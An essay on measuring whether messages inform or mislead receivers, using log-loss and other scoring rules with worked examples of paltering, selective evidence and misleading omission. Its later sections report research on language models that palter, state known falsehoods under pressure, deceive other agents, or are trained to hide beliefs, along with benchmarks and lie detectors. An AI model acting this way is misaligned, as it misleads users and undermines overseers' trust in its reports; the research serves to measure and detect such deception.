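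Oddie argues that no choice of weights is enough. He relies on a principle he calls Proximity: if someone's credence is spread over several possibilities, moving all of it to one of those closest to the truth cannot make the person less accurate. Suppose one person is certain of "hot and dry", while another gives credence 1/2 to "hot and dry" and 1/2 to "cold and rainy". If both possibilities are one step from the truth, Proximity implies that the first person is at least as accurate as the second.

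If "hot" and "rainy" are scored separately, with a maximum penalty of 1 each, the certain person's total penalty is 1, because they are fully right about one and fully wrong about the other. Under a strictly proper rule that treats truth and falsehood alike, the penalty for a credence of 1/2 must be less than 1/2. Otherwise, someone with that credence could expect to do just as well by claiming certainty. The undecided person has a credence of 1/2 in both, so their total is below 1, which violates Proximity. Oddie extends the proof to every weighting that respects the distances between the possibilities. If the weights may depend on which possibility is true, he also needs the principle that replacing a possibility with a closer one improves accuracy.

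Dunn replies that Proximity is false, because the certain person has overcommitted to one particular falsehood. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, agrees that closeness is only one thing that matters. Another is how evenly people spread their credence over falsehoods, because people who may have to bet at unknown odds lose less on average if they divide a given amount of credence between two falsehoods. This reply seems right for judging signals, since the buyer who is torn between two and four bedrooms still has a reason to check, unlike the buyer who is certain of four.

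Schoenfield proposes a weaker requirement. If two people's credences are the same except that the values for two states on the same side of the truth are swapped, the person with more credence in the state closer to the truth must count as more accurate. Scores built from "at most" questions, including the ranked probability score, satisfy this requirement.

The restriction to one side is necessary. If the house has three bedrooms, credences of (0.91, 0.05, 0, 0.03, 0.01) have a ranked probability score of 1.751. Moving 0.04 of credence from two bedrooms to five gives (0.91, 0.01, 0, 0.03, 0.05), which is further from the truth on average but scores better, at 1.683. The squared penalty for heavily underestimating the house is so steep that shifting credence even to a large overestimate improves the score. Schoenfield shows that average distance avoids this, but it is improper.

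Douven proves that multiplying each squared error in the Brier rule by that answer's distance from the truth always produces an improper rule. Under one such rule, David would expect a lower penalty if he changed his credences from (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.146, 0.548, 0.306) without any new evidence. If he kept changing them to lower his expected penalty, he would end up at (0.083, 0.833, 0.083), and so would Emma and Frank. Douven considers improper rules acceptable for grading people who don't know the rule, since they cannot adapt their answers to it. That defence does not apply to grading senders, who could still get credit for changing David's credences without evidence.

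Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, answers Oddie by scoring only mutually exclusive answers and choosing the weights after the truth is known. This blocks a step in Oddie's proof, but because the weights depend on the truth, the rule becomes improper again. Mărginean's examples are more useful because they show that numerical distance can be a poor measure of closeness to the truth. If a house contains 90 legs and everyone in it has two, a guess of 94 is arguably closer than 91. The event behind Romania's national day happened in 1918, but someone who dates it to 1859, when two of the country's principalities united, arguably knows more than someone who says 1929.

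In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, McCutcheon uses log-loss to construct a strictly proper score for distances like these, which need not follow a line. For each pair of states, McCutcheon treats the two as a single answer and computes the log-loss on the resulting question, then adds up the results for all the pairs, with more weight for pairs that are closer together. Credence in a near neighbour of the truth therefore counts as correct on one of the heavily weighted questions. With weights of 1/(1 + distance), one of McCutcheon's suggestions, the near beliefs about the bedrooms score 0.82 bits better than the far ones. The construction shows that a strictly proper score can reward closeness, though not in the strong form that Oddie demands. The score is still infinite for some receivers who give the truth no credence, and McCutcheon leaves open whether a bounded score could do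 the same.

### Measures of semantic information

A separate tradition scores a statement's content instead of the receiver's beliefs. Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured content as 1 minus the statement's probability. More exact statements score higher whether or not they are true, and a contradiction scores highest because its probability is zero. The philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to remove this oddity by measuring how far a statement is from the actual situation. For a false description made of several claims, the "degree of inaccuracy" is the share of the claims that are false, and the informativeness is 1 minus the square of that share. A description with one error in six claims scores 0.972.

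Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, finds that this measure does not work as intended. A description that is wrong on every point scores zero, a score Floridi meant to reserve for contradictions and tautologies. An actual contradiction scores above zero because it contains at least one true claim. Coghill's replacement measures misinformation and vacuity separately and subtracts both from 1. It gives contradictions a score of zero, but it also gives every statement the same score as its denial. Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies. Anyone who knows which guard lies can learn the right door from either.

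The puzzle shows what an informed listener can work out, but little about the statement itself. A credulous listener who asks the liar walks through the wrong door. A measure that gives a true statement and its denial the same value has the same defect as an influence measure, so we can't use it to tell informing from deceiving.

Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, offers a measure that fits better with accuracy scores. Lu lets a statement be true to a degree, t(s), which is 1 for states that fit it perfectly and falls toward 0 for states that fit it badly. The receiver multiplies each prior credence by t(s) and rescales. If t̄ is the average of t(s) under the prior, the information about the true state x is

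log₂ [t(x) / t̄] = −log₂ t̄ − distortion, where distortion = −log₂ t(x)

One of Lu's examples is a satellite navigation pointer that shows a train slightly off the railway line. A passenger who treats the pointer as approximate can still conclude that the train is on the nearest stretch of track.

Lu's quantity is the accuracy gain of a receiver who takes statements as approximate. If every t(s) is 0 or 1, the gain from a true statement is −log₂ q₀(E). Suppose the buyer treats "four bedrooms" as a rough figure, with t falling off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one bedroom. The statement then scores 1.083 bits if the house has four bedrooms, 0.362 bits if it has three or five, −1.802 bits if it has two, and −5.409 bits if it has one.

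So log-loss can reward a near miss, provided the receiver allows for one. An experimenter who measures the buyer's credences doesn't need to choose the curve, because the credence for three bedrooms already reflects any allowance the buyer makes. The experimenter still needs the ranked probability score to compare receivers who give the truth the same credence but differ in how far from the truth the rest of their credence lies.

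### Messages that are right on some points and wrong on others

Suppose the seller of the house says it has a garage and a garden. The buyer started with a credence of 0.5 in each claim and regards the two as unrelated.

| Question | True answer | Credence in it before | Credence in it after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a garage? | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.848 bits |
| Is there a garden? | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.322 bits |
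| Both together | Yes, no | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.474 bits |

By the chain rule of probability, log-loss gives the same total whether we score two questions together or in stages, so the gains add up. If a and b are the true answers,

total gain = log₂ [q₁(a) / q₀(a)] + log₂ [q₁(b|a) / q₀(b|a)]

The second term uses the buyer's credence in b on the assumption that a is true. This assumption makes no difference if the questions are unrelated, so separate scores can be added, but if the questions are correlated, adding separate scores counts some information twice. Suppose a buyer gives credences of 0.4 to a house having both damp and mould, 0.4 to neither, and 0.1 to each one alone. The house has both, and the seller admits to the damp. The buyer's credence in damp rises from 0.5 to 1, and their credence in mould rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Scored separately, these are gains of 1 bit and 0.678 bits.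 But the credence in the full truth has only doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8, so the total gain is 1 bit. The second term adds nothing because the buyer already thought mould was 80% likely if there was damp, and the seller's admission didn't change that.

The sum of the separate scores can even have the opposite sign to the joint score. In one of Dunn's examples, three propositions A, B and C are all true, but a man thinks that if A is true, B and C are probably false. When he learns A, his credence in it rises from 0.2 to 1, while his credences in B and C fall from about 0.81 to 0.03. Scored separately and added, the three changes come to a loss of about 7.2 bits. But his credence that all three are true rises fivefold, a gain of about 2.3 bits. Dunn considers the change a bad trade, and it is for someone who needs to know about B and C individually. The joint score instead shows that the man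 learned something true, and that his own assumptions lowered his credences in B and C.

Weighting the questions by importance can change the sign of the total score. If the garage matters twice as much to the buyer as the garden, the seller's message scores 2 × 0.848 − 1.322 = +0.374, so it counts as informative. The score becomes positive once the garage matters about 1.56 times as much as the garden.

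Weighting can also make accuracy depend on questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. In another of Dunn's examples, the weather will be both rainy and windy. A forecaster gives credence 0.1 to that outcome and 0.3 to each of the other three, then rules out a calm, dry evening. Her credences in rain and in wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57. But her credence in the false claim that exactly one will occur also rises, from 0.6 to 0.86. If she most wants to avoid that mistake, she has become less accurate on what matters to her.

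If the questions are correlated, the weighted total can also depend on the order of the questions. Suppose mould counts twice as much as damp. If the researcher scores damp first, the seller's admission earns 1 bit for damp and nothing further for mould, a total of 1. If the researcher scores mould first, the admission earns 2 × 0.678 for mould and 0.322 for damp given mould, a total of 1.678. A researcher who uses weights has to fix the order too, or score the questions separately and accept some double-counting.

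Dunn would base the weights on the interests of the person holding the beliefs or of whoever is scoring them. Those interests vary with the purpose, as in Schoenfield's example, where a host counting chairs cares whether about 15 guests will come, while a host planning a game for pairs cares whether the number is even. In a house sale, the buyer could rank the features before talking to the seller, a researcher could weight them by their effect on the price, or a regulator could list the facts that matter most to buyers. The seller should not choose the weights, because a seller who has lied about the garden would put all the weight on the garage. Anyone else should choose them before seeing the results and publish the score for each question, so that readers with different priorities can recalculate the total.

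## Scoring true statements that mislead

People often mislead one another with true statements, but a true statement never worsens the receiver's log-loss if the receiver takes it literally and we score beliefs about the full state. Suppose a used car has either faulty brakes, a faulty engine or no fault, and a buyer gives these states credences of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The seller knows that the brakes are faulty and says "the engine is fine", which is true. Whether this informs or misleads the buyer depends on which question we score and on what the buyer takes the statement to imply.

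### The choice of question

A literal-minded buyer rules out the faulty engine and rescales the other two credences. The credence in faulty brakes rises from 0.1 to 0.167, a gain of 0.737 bits. But most buyers mainly want to know whether the car is faulty at all. This car is faulty, yet the buyer's credence that it has a fault falls from 0.5 to 0.167, a loss of 1.585 bits.

The chain rule reconciles the two scores. The question "Which state is the car in?" splits into "Is it faulty?" and "If so, what is wrong with it?" On the first question, the buyer loses 1.585 bits. On the second, the buyer's credence in the right answer rises from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 2.322 bits, so the net gain is 2.322 − 1.585 = 0.737 bits. The buyer now knows where a fault would be but doubts that there is one. A mechanic who already knew that the car was faulty would gain the full 2.322 bits and go straight to the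 brakes.

The buyer's inference is reasonable. By the buyer's own credences, 60% of such cars have a sound engine but only 20% of the faulty ones do, so a sound engine is evidence against a fault.

Almost any true statement misleads on some question. Let p be the receiver's credence in the exact truth and e their credence in the statement, both before hearing it. The claim "either the exact truth holds or the statement is false" is true, but hearing the statement changes a literal-minded receiver's credence in this claim from p + 1 − e to p/e, which is lower whenever the statement rules something out and still leaves more than one state open. For the car, the claim amounts to "the brakes or the engine is faulty", which matters a great deal to the buyer. If the seller of a three-bedroom house says it has "at least two bedrooms", the claim is "the house has either one bedroom or three", which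 no buyer needs to know.

A researcher who looks for a question on which a true statement misleads will therefore nearly always find one. The safeguard is to base the question on the decision the receiver faces, and to choose it before seeing any results. If the buyer would pay for an inspection whenever their credence in a fault is above 0.25, the seller's remark has led them to skip it, so the question to score is "Is the car faulty?"

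The Brier penalty reflects some of this harm even on the three-way question. It rises from 1.22 to 1.389 because so much credence has moved to "no fault".

### What the seller leaves unsaid

Most buyers look beyond the literal meaning of a seller's words and ask themselves why the seller said this and not something else. The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. It arises because listeners expect a cooperative speaker to mention whatever is relevant.

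Suppose the buyer assumes that the seller would have mentioned any fault, and ends up with credences of 0.95 in "no fault" and 0.05 in faulty brakes. The credence in the exact truth has halved, so the buyer now loses 1 bit even on the three-way question. The words' literal content still adds 0.737 bits, but the inference from the seller's silence subtracts 1.737.

By Bayes' rule, the buyer's credences imply a belief that someone selling a car with faulty brakes would say "the engine is fine" and nothing else about 26% as often as someone selling a sound car. If the figure were above 56%, the remark would make the buyer more accurate on the three-way question. A suspicious buyer might think the remark much more likely from a seller with something to hide. If the buyer thought it 7.5 times as likely, their credence in faulty brakes would rise to 0.6.

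| Buyer's interpretation | Credence in faulty brakes afterwards | Gain on "Which state is it in?" | Gain on "Is it faulty?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.167 | +0.737 bits | −1.585 bits |
| "A fault would have come up" | 0.05 | −1 bit | −3.322 bits |
| "Why mention only the engine?" | 0.6 | +2.585 bits | +0.263 bits |

A fact-checker would give the same verdict, "true", in all three rows.

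### Selected evidence

A seller can also mislead by choosing which evidence to show. Suppose faulty brakes malfunction on one drive in five, and the seller has a record of the car's last twenty drives. The seller accurately describes five drives on which the brakes worked. A buyer who treats these as a random sample will assume that sound brakes would work on all five drives with certainty, and faulty ones with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.328. If the buyer started from the literal-minded credence of 0.167 in faulty brakes, it falls to 0.062, a loss of 1.44 bits.

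But someone selling a car with faulty brakes can almost always find five good drives among twenty, whereas a random sample of five would look clean about a third of the time. The description should therefore not have changed the buyer's credence. Checking the five drives would turn up nothing wrong, because the seller left out how they were chosen.

News is selective too, since rare events get more coverage than common ones. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false Facebook post about microchips in the COVID-19 vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination. Readers who treat the article as typical will overestimate the risk.

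Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, used experiments with 18,725 people, crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced each viewer's intention to get vaccinated more than unflagged sceptical posts did, but far fewer people saw them. According to CIDRAP's news report on the research, *Study*, unflagged sceptical posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, and flagged posts lowered it by 0.05.

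This is strong evidence that fact-checkers missed most of the influence, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of people's beliefs, because an intention is not a belief and an unflagged post may still be false. To measure accuracy, the study would have had to ask people how risky they thought the vaccine was and compare their answers with the actual risk.

### Experiments on paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Its opening example is Bill Clinton's reply in January 1998 to a question about Monica Lewinsky, "There is not a sexual relationship." The present-tense statement was accurate because the relationship had ended months earlier.

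In their most informative experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land, and trained assistants played the buyers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial use. Every buyer secretly planned to use it commercially. When the owners asked about the buyers' plans, some buyers told the truth and some said they would build housing. The rest paltered, giving true but misleading answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

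| Buyer's answer | Owners who then believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price the owner would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie. The differences were not statistically significant, but the sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate one.

The experiment shows that the palter left owners' beliefs far short of the truth, but not whether it made them less accurate than before. Owners already knew that the buyer's firm developed housing, so many of them probably expected housing from the start, and no group went without an answer for comparison. Neither difference can be computed in bits, because the researchers asked each owner for a single best guess and a rating of how sure they were, not for probabilities.

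In a later experiment, real participants on both sides negotiated by online chat. Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter (mislead with true statements) and others to answer honestly, and analysed 98 pairs. When the buyer had been told to palter, 83% of owners came away wrongly expecting housing to be built, against 38% when the buyer had been told to be honest. The two groups of buyers differed less than their instructions suggest, because only 51% of those told to be honest gave an honest answer, and 20% paltered anyway.

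One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who handled the data, three of the other four authors say the only data Gino helped collect was for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth does not know. In that survey, 52% reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% reported lying. The two experiments above do not depend on this survey.

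### Language models that palter

Training a language model to please its users can make it palter more. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI assistants that advise shoppers, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The assistant has information about each product's features, while the shopper sees only the price. Another language model judged whether each answer contained paltering, such as praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% after training, and by 7.9% and 4.1% on two other sets of test questions.

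Outright falsehoods became more common too. When a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after.

Liang and colleagues also compared the assistants' habits with how well the shoppers' decisions turned out. Before training, paltering in an answer was associated with a drop of 0.49 in their measure of the shopper's benefit, about the same as for unverified claims. After training the drop was 0.89, the largest of any habit they studied. This comparison comes closer to scoring the effect on the receiver than counting falsehoods would. However, it adjusts only for the other habits, not for the product. An assistant has the most incentive to palter about a poor product, which would have been a bad purchase anyway, so some of the drop may be due to the products rather than the paltering.

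Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is also hard to label. Agreement among human raters about these habits was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority of raters in 70% to 90% of cases.

Models that set out to deceive also often do so with true statements. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, had language models mislead one another in a text-based role-playing game, and 88.5% of the successful deceptions used true statements with slanted framing.

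### Fact-checks, audits and belief scores

Existing tests of language models mostly check for false statements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception. All of them tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on true but misleading statements. They say the gap exists because omission and misleading truths are harder to test, since the first requires judging what the model should have said and the second requires judging what the reader would infer.

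Several projects from 2026 address the first of these tasks. *ASSERT* (2026) offers a rubric for auditing conversations that counts implicature and selective omission as well as false assertions. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) breaks the information given to a model into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3 by its importance. For each fact, an AI auditor then gives the model four grades from 0 to 1, for leaving the fact out, distorting it, changing the subject and obscuring it. The final index is the weighted average of these grades.

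This would pick up the car seller's silence about the brakes, but averaging would shrink its effect on the index. Suppose the only two facts are that the engine is fine and the brakes are faulty, weighted equally. If the auditor gives the omission a 1 and everything else a 0, the brakes score 0.25 and the index is 0.125. Cai and colleagues grade the answer against the facts, not anyone's beliefs, so the index would also be the same for all three buyers in the earlier table.

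*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) comes closer to belief scoring. It detects misleading omissions in news previews by comparing the interpretation a preview suggests with the one the full article supports. The full article serves as the reference, so nobody has to list in advance what the preview should have included.

Abdulhai and colleagues measure the listener's beliefs directly. Their belief measure had a correlation of 0.788 with human ratings, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements. They also present two dialogues in which they say the belief measure detects misleading language that other measures miss, but the published readings of the listeners' beliefs do not support this.

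In one dialogue, a charity worker praises a planned kitchen in Kenya throughout but never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children. An AI judge flags none of the worker's statements as deceptive, while the belief measure gives a fairly high score of 0.25. The whole score comes from two changes in the last reading of the donor's beliefs. The donor starts to believe, falsely, that the charity has high administrative costs, and stops believing in the kitchen, which is real. The paper attributes the score to the omission, but before the worker spoke, the donor already believed that the charity had helped 100 children, and the omission only left that belief in place.

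In the other dialogue, a nutritionist makes a hedged remark about giving up carbohydrates. The exercise stipulates that giving them up is good for energy, but the patient stopped believing this several turns before the remark.

These changes look more like errors in simulating the listener or reading its beliefs than effects of misleading speech. They show how much belief scores depend on a realistic listener, though they don't undermine the general case for using them. The charity worker's real omission was leaving the donor's false belief uncorrected. That scores zero when the donor's beliefs are compared with the prior, and would show up only in a comparison with a more candid message.

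### False statements that everyone discounts

A false statement can leave the receiver better informed. Suppose all the car dealers in a town call a car "perfect" if it has no fault and "nearly perfect" if it has one, and local buyers know this. For the car with faulty brakes, "nearly perfect" is false, but it raises a local buyer's credence in a fault from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. A visitor who believes the dealer, and whose credence in a fault drops from 0.5 to 0.1, loses 2.322 bits.

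Sobel proves a general version of this for games in which both players share a language and the choice of message does not itself affect either player's payoff. Whenever messages influence what the receiver does in equilibrium, there is another equilibrium with the same outcomes in which the sender lies and the receiver interprets the words differently. Sobel still classifies these statements as lies, along with impossible ones such as "I support you 1000%".

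In advertising law, "puffery" is exaggerated praise that no reasonable customer takes literally, such as "the best car in the world". If every seller says this about every car, buyers learn nothing from it and it scores zero. Liang and colleagues' findings on what they call empty rhetoric fit this pattern. For example, one assistant wrote that a red car "combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone". Such language became 39.8% more common after training, but it had no significant relationship with how well shoppers did, before or after training.

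### Responsibility for the listener's inference

One objection is that belief scores penalize speakers for their listeners' bad inferences. If a buyer is convinced that red cars never break down, a seller who truthfully says "it's red" will make that buyer's beliefs less accurate, but nobody would blame the seller. Abdulhai and colleagues accept that their measure can overstate deception when a listener misreads the speaker or makes too much of a small cue. The car seller could likewise take credit for the 0.737 bits in the words and blame the buyer for the other 1.737.

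This defence is weaker than it looks, because inferring something from silence is often good reasoning. Suppose the buyer is right about sellers in general, and those with faulty brakes say only "the engine is fine" about 26% as often as those with sound cars. Then 5% of the cars described this way have faulty brakes, and a credence of 0.05 is exactly right. Buyers who make the inference are on average 0.093 bits more accurate than buyers who stick to the literal meaning. The seller who keeps quiet about faulty brakes exploits this inference, which works because most other sellers are more forthcoming.

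Speakers can also often foresee the inference. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 130 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start and needed a mechanic. A buyer had asked about engine problems. The participants had to pick the reply that would earn the most money, assuming they were unwilling to say anything untrue. One reply disclosed the repairs, and the other said that the car drove smoothly and had just started without trouble in freezing weather. At first 78% picked the second reply, and most of the others switched when the researchers repeated the question. Repeating the question strongly hinted that their first answer was wrong, so 78% is the better estimate. Those who chose the second reply could tell which true statement would hide the problem, though the researchers did not ask them to predict what the buyer would believe.

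People who palter nevertheless judge themselves more leniently than their targets do. On a seven-point scale of ethics, the sellers in this experiment rated themselves 3.42 on average, while people in the buyer's position rated the seller 2.49. In a further experiment, sellers rated themselves lower if the buyer had asked directly about the engine (2.74) than if the buyer had not (3.41). The direct question makes it hard to claim that the buyer's mistake was unforeseeable.

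Researchers can test the seller's defence by showing the same statement to a sample of ordinary buyers, so that one person's theory about red cars has little effect on the result. They can report the literal part of the score separately from the part due to inference. They can also ask the seller beforehand what a typical buyer will believe. A seller who predicts a credence of 0.05 in faulty brakes has foreseen the loss of 1 bit, but one who expects the buyer to ask about the brakes next has not. Whether foresight is enough to make a misleading statement deceptive is a separate question.

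## Scoring a signal when the truth is not known

Suppose a seller's remark raises a buyer's credence that a house has a garage from 0.5 to 0.9, and nobody can check whether it has one. The buyer has gained 0.848 bits if there is a garage and lost 2.322 bits if there isn't. We can calculate both numbers from the buyer's credences, but we can't tell which one applies without knowing whether there is a garage.

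To get a single score we need a reference distribution to stand in for the truth. If it gives the garage a probability of r, the expected gain is

0.848r − 2.322(1 − r)

This is zero at r = 0.73. The remark counts as informing the buyer under any reference above 0.73 and as misleading the buyer under any reference below it. With two states, every change of credence has a break-even point like this between the old credence and the new one.

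The buyer cannot supply r, because receivers who trust their new credences always expect to have gained. The reference has to come from another source, such as the sender, later events, experts or other informants.

### The sender's own beliefs

Under one definition, a sender deceives a receiver if the sender expects the message to leave the receiver more surprised on learning the truth than they would have been without it. Log-loss measures this surprise, so a message is deceptive when its expected gain, calculated from the sender's credences, is negative.

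Suppose a seller has a credence of 0.7 that the roof will last ten years, and the buyer starts at 0.5. If the seller's remarks move the buyer to 0.7, the seller should expect a gain of

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) = +0.119 bits

If the seller instead talks the buyer up to 0.95, the result is

0.7 × log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.05/0.5) = −0.348 bits

The second set of remarks raises the buyer's credence too far above the seller's own. Milder exaggeration still leaves the buyer better off than before, and the expected gain turns negative only when the buyer's credence passes about 0.86.

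This definition separates honest error from deception. In the garage example, the remark raises the buyer's credence from 0.5 to 0.9 whatever the seller believes, so we can vary the seller's credence and the facts independently.

| Seller's credence in the garage | Is there a garage? | Gain the seller expects | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | +0.690 bits | +0.848 bits |
| 0.95 | No | +0.690 bits | −2.322 bits |
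| 0.1 | Yes | −2.005 bits | +0.848 bits |
| 0.1 | No | −2.005 bits | −2.322 bits |

The second row is an honest mistake. In the third, the seller tried to mislead the buyer and told the truth by accident.

The sender also has to predict how the receiver will respond. A seller who expected the buyer's belief to move to 0.7 did not deceive the buyer by this definition, even if the buyer overreacted and moved to 0.95.

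Comparing the receiver's new credences with the sender's gives the wrong answer when the sender expects the receiver's response to depend on the truth. Suppose a driver and a mechanic both think a noise is equally likely to come from the brakes or a wheel bearing. The driver describes the noise, expecting the mechanic to end up with a credence of 0.95 in whichever is right. The mechanic's credences, which started out the same as the driver's, will then be 1.198 bits away from them. The comparison counts this as a loss of accuracy, but the driver expects the mechanic to gain 0.926 bits of accuracy. The calculation therefore has to average over combinations of a true state and a response, weighting each by how likely the sender thinks it is.

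Whether people call a statement a lie also depends heavily on what the speaker believes. Sobel describes an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that differed in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that people most often classified as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

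Scoring a signal by the sender's beliefs gives a good score to some senders whose beliefs are inaccurate. A seller who has never inspected the roof, or who has talked themselves into optimism, can expect to inform buyers while regularly misleading them. Sobel notes that a law against lying might need an objective standard for this reason. When both are available, it makes sense to calculate one score from the sender's beliefs and another from an outside reference.

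### Finding out what a sender believes

Senders who want to mislead a receiver also have a reason to misreport their beliefs to a researcher. The usual remedy is to ask senders about their beliefs in a setting where they gain nothing by lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a factual claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to say something false about the claim. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. Another AI model judges what position each answer takes. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a program marks the answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. If the neutral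 answers conflict, the model has no belief to contradict and cannot count as lying.

The test compares a model's statements with its beliefs, so a model can be honest and wrong. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of beliefs but at −0.60 with honesty. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples themselves and agreed with the automated labels on 86.4% of them. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

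The paper lists rates for ten models, which lied in 27% to 63% of cases. The top two models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard lie in under 4%. But progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false, if it judges them to be fairly harmless.

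The leaderboard's honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so it also includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds a normalized score that counts only cases where the model's knowledge is identifiable. If a model lies in 20% of cases and has no clear belief in another 30%, its leaderboard score is 80% and its normalized score is 71%.

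*Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's five neutral answers and its statement under pressure, then infers what the model believes. On factual questions, the detector scored 0.978 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed lies and false alarms. A reconstruction of MASK's step-by-step procedure scored 0.780 because errors at each step compounded. The tested model had only about 2 billion parameters.

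A harder problem is that a model's answers in the neutral setting may not show what it believes under pressure. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. If so, Gemini was sincere when it said "I am Qwen", although this contradicts what it says elsewhere.

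A model may also think it is writing fiction. In one MASK example, a secret service agent has to tell the president whether documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. If a model assumes its reader knows the scene is invented, it expects no one to update on the false statement. The expected gain is then zero, and the statement is not deceptive by the definition above.

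In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build test cases with better evidence of belief. They trained 13 versions of two language models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One version believed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The translations are better evidence of the belief than an answer to a direct question, because the model is not trying to hide the belief when it translates.

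They then tested four lie detectors, scoring each by the average of its detection rates for lies and honest answers, so that guessing scores 0.5. Three used the models' internal activity or their answers to follow-up questions. The median scores of these three were 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The fourth read the model's written reasoning and scored 0.82, but this overstates its accuracy because the researchers had kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that some circularity is unavoidable, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. The test cases can therefore include only lies that somebody has found a way to detect.

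They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. An accuracy score is even more demanding because it requires a credence. The seller who gives the roof a 0.7 chance of lasting and persuades the buyer that the chance is 0.95 would probably pass a test like MASK, since the seller believes the roof will last. To detect exaggeration, a researcher has to ask for a probability in the neutral setting, or estimate one from how often the sender gives each answer.

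### Waiting for the outcome

The answers to some questions become known later. In these cases, a researcher can record the receiver's credences before and after a forecast, wait for the outcome, and then compute the ordinary accuracy gain without using anyone's beliefs about the question as a reference.

A single outcome is weak evidence about the sender, but the average gain over many outcomes approaches the expected gain under the true probabilities. If a seller correctly believes a roof has a 0.7 probability of lasting and moves buyers from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain is 0.485 bits if the roof lasts and −0.737 bits if it doesn't. These results vary so much that it takes about 90 independent roofs before the average of 0.119 bits is two standard errors above zero. If the seller instead talks buyers up to 0.95, it takes about 125 roofs before the average is two standard errors below zero.

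It also takes ten years to confirm that a roof has lasted, while failures show up earlier, which creates a selection problem. Suppose an adviser raises clients' credence that certain companies will go bankrupt within five years from 0.5 to 0.8, and half of them do. The adviser's true average is a loss of 0.322 bits. After one year, the only settled cases are the companies that have already gone bankrupt, each of which scores a gain of 0.678 bits. A researcher who scored only those cases would wrongly conclude that the adviser was informative. Scoring each forecast only after its deadline, even if the event happens earlier, avoids this error.

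Senders can also choose what to forecast. A vague forecast such as "tensions may rise" can't be scored as right or wrong, so a sender who is precise about safe predictions and vague about risky ones will have a good record. To avoid this, a researcher can ask receivers a fixed list of questions, including ones about which the sender made no precise claim. This still leaves questions that no event will settle, such as whether a patient who recovered would have done so without the drug.

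Finally, a forecast may change the outcome. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. The score counts the rumour as informative, although the bank might have survived without it.

### Correcting for errors in labels

When nobody can wait, an expert can inspect the house and label it "garage" or "no garage". Experts make mistakes, so treating their labels as the truth biases the score. If there is a garage and the expert is wrong 10% of the time, a buyer whose belief in a garage rises from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits on average, instead of 0.848.

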